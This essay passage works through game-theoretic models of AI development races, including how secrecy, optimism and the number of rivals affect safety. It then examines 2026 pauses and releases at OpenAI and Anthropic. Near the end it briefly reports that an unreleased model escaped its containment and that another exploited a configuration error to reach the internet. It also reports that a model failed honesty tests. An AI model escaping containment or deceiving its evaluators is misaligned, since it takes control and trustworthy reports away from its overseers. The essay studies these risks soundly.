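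If s is 0.1, it takes about 92 years to go from one careless company to 99. With a 1% chance of a severe storm each year, there is a 60% chance that one strikes in that time, while at least one careful company is left to take over the ruined companies' business. If s is 0.5, the same change takes only about 18 years, and the chance falls to 17%. Fiercer competition therefore makes it less likely that a storm will strike before the careful companies are gone.

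If a storm costs a careless company 50, it loses an average of 0.5 a year, five times what it gains from skipping inspections when s is 0.1. Over many centuries, careful companies would earn more. But companies expand or fail according to what they have earned so far, so careless ones still have a 40% chance of taking over before the first storm.

Once nobody inspects, a storm ruins everyone, so it no longer favours caution. Bilancini and colleagues note that when strategies spread only by imitation, one that nobody uses can never return. Inspections would come back only if somebody reinvented them, found them in old records or brought them in from elsewhere. Caution therefore recovers more easily where new contestants keep arriving.

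Timing matters less when bold contestants run into trouble separately. If uninspected bridges fell down one at a time, some careless companies would fail during the takeover, and in a large population the results would be close to the averages. Small, frequent losses also restrain boldness better than rare disasters do. Suppose skipping inspections gains a company 0.1 a year but leads to minor damage about once a decade, with a loss of 2 each time. The average loss is 0.2 a year, so the practice starts to die out immediately. A storm that causes a loss of 200 once in a thousand years produces the same average loss, but has only a 9% chance of arriving before the careful companies are almost gone.

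## Models of an AI race in which the size of the danger is unknown

In the toll-bridge example, companies copied whoever earned more and never weighed up the danger. In most models of AI races, developers do weigh it up, but they may still accept a high chance of disaster. These developers know how likely a disaster is. If they underestimated that likelihood by even a modest amount, the race could become much more dangerous.

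### A race in which precautions slow teams down

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

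A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that every team chooses the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ. But its AI has become more dangerous by ε. This matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n, so the team loses ε/n. The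 gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(en),

and the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams take full precautions.

The table shows the chance of disaster when teams know nothing about capabilities, when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
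| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. Each team in a crowded race is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster by skipping precautions, but cutting corners improves its chances of winning just as much. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With μ at 8 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 1.6% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

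Knowledge is dangerous because it lets teams work out when reducing safety is to their advantage. When everyone's capabilities are public, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second-best team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster, and one that is ahead by 0.1 runs a 90% risk.

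### Does ignorance of rivals help or harm?

In Johnson and Fowler's model of overconfidence, contestants who knew each other's strength never fought, and selection favoured more bias when they knew less. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to contradict this, because in its model teams are safest when they know nothing.

The difference is in what the weaker side can do. Johnson and Fowler's contestants can't change their strength, so one that learns it is slightly weaker gives way, and no harm is done. A team that learns it is slightly behind in an AI race can catch up by dropping precautions, which makes knowledge of a near-tie very dangerous. In both models, a large known gap is safe because the weaker side has no reason to compete.

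Johnson and Fowler ask which bias spreads over many contests, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no bias. Even a team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, knows how capabilities are distributed, so its estimates are right on average. Publishing developers' capabilities could therefore weaken selection for overconfidence but still make the leading developers less careful.

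The harmful effect of public information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a race in which luck matters. Two states choose between safety and performance as before, but a state with a performance lead of d wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md)),

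where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 65% of the time if m is 2 and 82% of the time if m is 5. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into *Racing to the Precipice*.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In a less decisive race, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so it is less tempting. If two states know nothing about capabilities, μ is 1 and enmity is 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster when the better performer always wins, 31% when decisiveness (m) is 5, and 0% when m is 2.

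The effect of sharing information also depends on how decisive the race is. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close drastically cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead guarantees victory. Secrecy about capabilities is therefore a poor general rule. It helps in highly decisive races, which they expect when a new technology refines an existing one, but not when developers are still searching for an approach that works.

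### Safe and unsafe developers

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers adopt strategies by imitating others instead of calculating which is best. Developers meet in pairs and race through W rounds of work towards a final prize, B. Safe developers take every precaution. Unsafe developers take none and work s times as fast, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything they have earned. Conditional developers start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

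If the race is short, the final prize is much larger than anything developers earn along the way. With the prize per round set to 1, the average payoffs are roughly as follows.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers share the prize, but an unsafe developer racing a safe one wins all of it. Because the unsafe developer also wins sooner, s multiplies its payoff.

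Everyone is better off in a safe population than in an unsafe one if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which strategy imitation favours, Han and colleagues ask which does better when a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safety does better if 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two bounds on p are 33% and 78%. When p is below 33%, unsafe conduct is better for everyone and it spreads. When p is above 78%, safety is better for everyone and imitation favours it. In between, safety is better for everyone but unsafe conduct takes over. At p = 60%, for example, developers get an average payoff of 0.5 if all are safe and 0.3 if all are unsafe, but an unsafe developer among safe ones gets 0.6.

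The upper bound is less sharp than it looks. An unsafe newcomer in a safe population gets (1 − p)s, which is less than 1/2 once p passes 67%, so above that point a population that is already safe can stay safe. At p = 70%, safety spreads only if more than 82% of developers are safe to begin with, but at p = 90%, 18% is enough. Between 67% and 78%, the outcome depends as much on how many developers start out safe as on the size of the danger.

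With five developers in each race, the upper bound rises from 78% to 94%, because a safe developer loses if any of its four rivals is unsafe.

These bounds apply only to short races. In a race of a million rounds, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and Han and colleagues find a range in which safe conduct spreads even though everyone would gain from taking more risk. Suppose that in each round the pair earns 4 and each safe developer spends 1 on precautions, and that nobody detects unsafe work. Everyone then does better under unsafe conduct if p is below 50%, but conditional developers have the edge over unsafe ones once p exceeds 25%.

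This second result depends on the payoff table's assumption that a conditional developer runs no risk of disaster itself after switching to unsafe conduct in response to an unsafe rival. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the 25% threshold would rise to 50%, and in this example the conduct that spreads would also be the conduct that is best. The case for encouraging developers to take more risks in a long race is therefore much weaker than the case for restraining them in a short one.

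### People who play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar race for at least five rounds. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe move also raised the player's risk of a setback, which reached 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who was unsafe throughout.

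The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either, but the state of the race did. The odds of an unsafe move rose by a factor of about 1.8 when a rival had just made one, and players tended to take more risks when they were behind than when they were ahead.

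The experimenters looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new test. The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to be unsafe. A setback could strike only a player who won or tied, so someone who was losing badly risked little by being unsafe. In a real race, a laggard's unsafe product can fail too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, suggests that falling behind doesn't always lead to recklessness. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

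Because the players knew the maximum risk, their conduct suggests that accurate warnings may have little effect on people who are watching a rival, but it doesn't show how people misjudge danger. Language models have since been tested in the same race, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that their policies were more extreme than those of human players.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

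Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls such precision fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Bomb designers sometimes chose the wrong one. An early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had neglected the effect of one isotope in the fuel.

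In Polborn's own model, each of N players chooses a level x, which is how freely it lets its technology operate. A catastrophe happens if anyone's x exceeds a threshold that nobody knows, so the chance of catastrophe, F(x), depends only on the x of the least restrained player. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and each wins with a probability proportional to its x^α. Winning is worth π, losing 0 and a catastrophe −1.

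A player that is more restrained than its most reckless rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level, and the one who values winning most determines what it is. The lowest level that can last is typically where

F′(x)x/(1 − F(x)) = (N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N).

The left side is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when x rises by 1%. The right side reflects how much a player gains by loosening its restrictions slightly.

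Suppose everything up to x = 1 is safe, each further unit adds ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and a catastrophe is twice as bad for a developer as winning is good. A lone developer would stay at x = 1 and run no risk. If two developers compete and α is 1.5, the risk is at least 4.3%. If α is 10, so that a small advantage nearly decides the contest, the risk is at least 45%.

With five rivals and α at 1.5, the minimum falls to 0.8%. Polborn concludes that two rivals are usually the worst case, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* finds that adding teams usually makes things worse. They disagree because in *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner's AI can cause the disaster, so a team in a crowded race can cut corners knowing that its shortcuts will probably never matter. Any player's technology can cause it in Polborn's model, so loosening restrictions adds the full danger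 however many rivals there are, but a small loosening is less likely to change who wins when there are more of them.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a third answer by modelling firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A merger of developers could therefore raise or lower the danger, depending on whether losing projects can cause a disaster and on what happens to their resources.

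### Who suffers from a disaster

These models also differ in who bears the loss:

- In the basic model of Han and colleagues, a disaster is a private loss that falls on the unsafe developer.
- In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the winner causes it and everyone suffers equally.
- In Polborn's model, the least restrained player causes it and everyone suffers equally.

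Han and colleagues report that their bounds for short races stay the same if the disaster also hits the unsafe developer's rival. In their version of a shared disaster, a safe rival loses only what it has earned from the race, which is almost nothing because it has already lost the prize. The result doesn't cover a disaster that destroys what developers had before the race began.

A large shared loss cancelled out of the equation for how strategies spread, but it still makes the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* more cautious. Each team acts on the reasoning that its own precautions make it more likely to survive, rather than copying whoever is ahead.

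Even a calculating developer may ignore a shared loss if it thinks its rival will deploy anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players who decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose deployment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses D. If there is no catastrophe, the first to deploy gains 10 and the other gains nothing. When the rival is about to deploy, deploying first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1D and waiting is worth −0.1D, so deploying first is better by 9 whatever the size of D. If D is 200, for example, deploying first is worth −11 and waiting is worth −20.

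Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss. The region grows as D grows, because a bigger catastrophe makes more deployments harmful without preventing any of them.

The conclusion depends on what the rival would do. If it would also wait, and each side would then gain 5 from a later and safer deployment, waiting is better than moving first when 5 is greater than 9 − 0.1D, which means D is above 40. Similarly, in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model describes players who have not yet started racing. The dispute is therefore about whether a developer can still influence its rival, which can't be settled mathematically. Tan proposes making the deployer liable, which adds a private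 loss, or making the winner share the prize.

### When developers underestimate the danger

Polborn's players don't know where the danger begins, but they agree on the odds, and the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* agree on what each precaution achieves. Real experts disagree about the risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said such risks were overstated.

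Adding optimism bias to the models is straightforward. Take two teams in *Racing to the Precipice* that know nothing about capabilities, with μ at 2 and enmity at 1. If they judge the danger correctly, they take full precautions. Suppose instead that they perceive only a fraction k of the danger, so they think an AI with safety s has a k(1 − s) chance of causing a disaster. Balancing the gain from cutting corners against the loss they expect now gives

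s = μ/(en) − (1 − k)/k,

or zero if this is negative.

| Share of the danger that teams perceive | Chosen safety | Disaster risk they expect | Actual disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.89 | 10% | 11% |
| 80% | 0.75 | 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 0.33 | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 100% |

Most of the harm from optimism comes from how it changes the teams' conduct. Teams that underestimate the danger by a fifth make only a small error when they take a 25% risk to be 20%, but with accurate beliefs they would have been cautious enough to face no risk at all. Optimism weakens their caution both by making precautions seem less useful and by making victory seem more valuable.

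In the model by Han and colleagues, a mistaken belief about p has no effect by itself, because developers copy whoever has earned more rather than acting on their beliefs. The bounds depend on the true p. But until a disaster strikes, unsafe developers appear to be winning, as the careless bridge companies did.

Beliefs about the danger matter if developers choose by calculating their expected payoffs. Suppose that s is 1.5 and the true probability of disaster, p, is 85%, but everyone believes it is 60%. Each developer expects 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 from cutting corners against a safe rival, compared with 0.5 from being safe, so everyone cuts corners. They average 0.11, when they could have had 0.5 by all being safe. A developer that underestimates p by more than a third will always cut corners, even if disaster is certain, because it will believe that p is below 67%.

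Optimism also affects which rules developers will accept. If the true p is 45%, unsafe conduct takes over whether or not developers know the true value. If they know it, they can see that a binding agreement to be safe would benefit them all, but if they think p is 30%, they believe such an agreement would make everyone poorer.

A single optimistic player can make the race more dangerous. In the example of Polborn's model with two rivals and α at 1.5, suppose one player thinks each unit of x adds only five percentage points of risk instead of ten. The lowest level at which this player will stop carries a true risk of 17%, up from 4.3%. Its rival estimates the risk correctly but goes to the same level, because holding back alone would no longer protect either of them.

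Overconfidence about one's own capability can have the opposite effect. When two teams in *Racing to the Precipice* each know only their own capability, and μ and enmity are both 1, a team's best safety level is half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.8 should choose 0.4, which gives it an 80% chance of winning. If it overestimates its capability as 1, it chooses 0.5 and wins only 60% of the time, but its AI is less likely to cause a disaster when it does win. If it underestimates its capability as 0.6, it chooses 0.3 and is certain to win, but its AI then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

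The accurate team has the highest average payoff, 0.32 compared with 0.30 for either of the others. But if only winning counts, this race favours teams that wrongly think they are behind. Fear of a rival that turned out to be far behind drove the first nuclear race. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

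### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous act can be likely even if nobody is biased or selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several actors who could each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each actor wants what is best for everyone and acts if it estimates that the step would do more good than harm. These estimates are correct on average but contain random errors.

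Suppose the step is really worth −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

1 − 0.841^N.

This is about 50% for four actors, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", because the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

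Those who act will look like optimists. In the example, they value the step at about 0.5 on average, although it is worth −1. The group as a whole is unbiased, and those who act are the members who overestimated the step's value the most. An observer who studied only them might wrongly conclude that the field attracts or rewards optimistic people.

Real bias makes the problem worse. If all five actors overestimate the value of the step by an average of 0.5, the chance that one of them goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%. The chance is also 84% if their estimates are unbiased but each would privately gain 0.5 by being the one to act.

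Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors should share information, defer to the group or demand a larger margin before they act alone. They calculate the best margin for a case in which good and bad steps are equally common and the values of the steps vary as much as the errors in the actors' estimates. With two actors, each should go ahead only if they estimate the step's value at more than 0.54. With four, the margin rises to 1, which cuts the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 from 50% to 9%. A step worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. If five actors voted instead, a majority would approve the harmful step only 3% of the time.

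These figures assume independent errors, but developers who read the same research and hire from the same laboratories will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, a group of five developers would be no more likely to act than a single developer, but a vote wouldn't help either, because all five would make the same mistake.

The remedies also assume that the actors share a goal. In a race, a developer that holds back may lose the prize to one that doesn't. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might produce a huge explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

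*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that the historical record doesn't support a general rule of deferring to others, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. This is a good reason not to apply the rule to every controversial act. But the historical record is weaker evidence about acts that could kill everyone, because if one had done so, nobody would be left to record it.

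## Are AI companies and governments being selected for boldness?

Race models describe hypothetical developers with known payoffs. In 2026, two real developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes a competing system called Claude), disclosed an unusual amount about what they hoped to gain, what they feared and when they slowed down. Both companies made bold and cautious decisions, and selection is only one of several processes that could explain them.

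### What the companies stand to win and lose

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and investors valued it at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. OpenAI was still private but was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

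Falling behind would also be expensive. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at nearly $900 billion. Many of these costs are fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, so slow growth could leave the company short of cash.

Before selling shares to the public, a US company must file a document called an S-1 that lists its risks. Anthropic's S-1 warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These losses would mostly be shared, and in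 the simplest models shared losses do not change bold contestants' lead. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote at length about dangers to its investors but said little about dangers to everyone else.

AI companies would bear some of the losses themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that people could sue it over harm from its models. A coalition of advocacy organisations is already suing it, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

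Suppose a company worth $2 trillion considers releasing a model that has a 99% chance of earning $50 billion and a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. On average, the release would earn $49.5 billion and do $100 billion of damage. But even if the courts bankrupted the company, its shareholders would lose at most $2 trillion, or $20 billion on average. On average, they would therefore gain $29.5 billion from a release that did about twice as much damage as it earned.

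However, AI companies can benefit from a rival's success. Google competes with Anthropic, but both Google and Microsoft bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that benefits when its rival succeeds has less reason to cut corners.

### How much rivals know about each other

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article critical of his proposals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks the American lead is larger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he particularly doubts that China would push far beyond the current frontier if American companies slowed down.

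Rivals can test a model once it is on sale, but they know much less about models that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. A rival that judged Anthropic only by its products could have been four months out of date, which is as large as the usual gap between American developers. In Johnson and Fowler's evolutionary model, errors this large relative to differences in strength give overconfidence a large advantage, provided that the prize is valuable enough.

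The companies also keep some information secret. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, but Anthropic redacted much of it. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers have comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

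People disagree even more about the danger, as the 2025 survey of AI experts showed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and argues that developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says Anthropic's latest commitment is like slowing to 85 km/h, when the only safe course is to stop the car.

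AI development seems to favour boldness because the prize is enormous, the worst losses would fall on everyone, and nobody can precisely measure the danger or a rival's unreleased models. If selection were at work, companies that gave up speed would lose customers, investors or staff to faster ones. But the evolutionary models give no exact prediction, because nobody knows how much a failed gamble would hurt the developer that took it, and a race between developers only loosely resembles a fight over a prize.

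### Bold decisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

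Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists this change alongside the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes both Calvin's list and Amodei's reply that Anthropic has also made costly cautious choices, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

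METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei called for the industry to slow down while METR was still gathering its evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity risk, and it was the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Google had meanwhile released four new frontier models in about five weeks, though this count comes from Freedom Bunker.

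The US government has been reluctant to restrain the companies. In September, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. That month he also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies, which pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. His administration also agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so it has accepted some precautions while refusing to slow development.

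### Cautious decisions

In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed system meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). That month, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* a several-week pause of its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error.

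OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

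Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz objects that evaluators are not getting everything the companies promised.

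On 30 November, Anthropic went further by delaying the main training of its next model from November to January and pausing general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving models to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued.

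Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start the training, so nobody outside the company can check the dates. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its S-1, and it released two other models ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in an S-1 has legal consequences.

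The two companies want rules that apply to everyone. Suppose one developer is 90 days ahead of another. If the leader alone waits 14 days, it loses about a sixth of its lead, and if it waits 90 days, it loses the whole lead. If both wait 90 days, the gap stays the same, because a shared delay cancels out just as a shared loss does. In an essay quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep caution from becoming "a competitive disadvantage".

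The argument is sound, but it also suits companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan would let established developers write the rules and shut others out.

### Did caution cost the companies anything?

OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead by being cautious. Neither statement includes a figure that outsiders could compare with the companies' results.

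Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than in the whole first half of the year, but Mowshowitz notes that its growth had slowed and was weak compared with OpenAI's. OpenAI paused training twice during the same quarter, so the figures don't show customers moving from a cautious company to a bold one.

Even if AI companies were being selected for boldness, sales figures might not show it yet. A training pause delays products that would have gone on sale months later, so Anthropic's decision to wait until January could not have affected its third-quarter sales. Those sales also depend on prices, the supply of computing power and the quality of models the company trained long before.

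Share prices respond faster but are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), then briefly fell below it the following week. They rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei announced the training delay. The rise suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss, but it may partly reflect purchases by funds that track MSCI's global stock indexes, which had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding the company that day.

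OpenAI's valuation, by contrast, fell. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but in November the reported figure was $1.25 trillion. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing until 2027. The pauses may have contributed, but investors had become more sceptical of AI spending in general during these weeks, and the two valuations may not count the new money in the same way.

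### Selection or something else?

George Price, who wrote the 1973 paper on animal fights with Maynard Smith, also devised an equation that separates selection from other kinds of change. Let qᵢ be company i's share of the market and zᵢ a measure of its caution, and write qᵢ′ and zᵢ′ for their values a year later. If the same companies remain, the change in the industry's average caution is

Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

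The first sum is the effect of selection, which moves market share between companies whose behavior stays the same. The second is the effect of companies changing their behavior, whether by choice, to copy a rival or to obey a new law.

Suppose two companies each have half the market. One delays its models by six weeks a year for safety and the other never delays, so the average delay, weighted by market share, is three weeks. A year later, the cautious company's share has fallen to 40%, and it has cut its delays to three weeks. The average is now 1.2 weeks. Selection accounts for 0.6 weeks of the fall, because 10% of the market moved from a company that delayed six weeks to one that didn't delay. The cautious company's decision to shorten its delays accounts for the other 1.2 weeks.

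The decisions of 2026 all belong in the second sum. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and in November, under the same chief executive, it delayed a model. OpenAI stopped training, resumed it and released a stronger model within about two months. Selection between companies with fixed policies can't produce such reversals. Selection could still have changed market shares at the same time, but detecting that would require a reliable measure of each company's caution, and critics and defenders disagree about how to classify the companies.

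| Explanation | Expected evidence | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bold companies gain market share at the expense of cautious ones | Revenue changed greatly, but not clearly in favour of the bold |
| Imitation | Companies adopt practices that benefited a rival | OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators before its benefits were clear |
| Deliberate choice | Companies change course after learning something new | OpenAI paused after its models escaped, and resumed after adding safeguards |
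| Regulation | Companies change together when the law changes | The White House Accord is voluntary |

Deliberate choice is the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. The reason for Anthropic's training delay is less clear, because the company says no incident caused it. Anthropic may have been concerned about future models, or it may have wanted to influence legislators or reassure the public. Companies can also change their conduct because they expect regulation, so the absence of binding rules doesn't rule out this explanation.

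Imitation can spread caution as well as boldness, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, caution helps a company attract staff. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's success also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so rivals may copy the safety practice, the racing or both.

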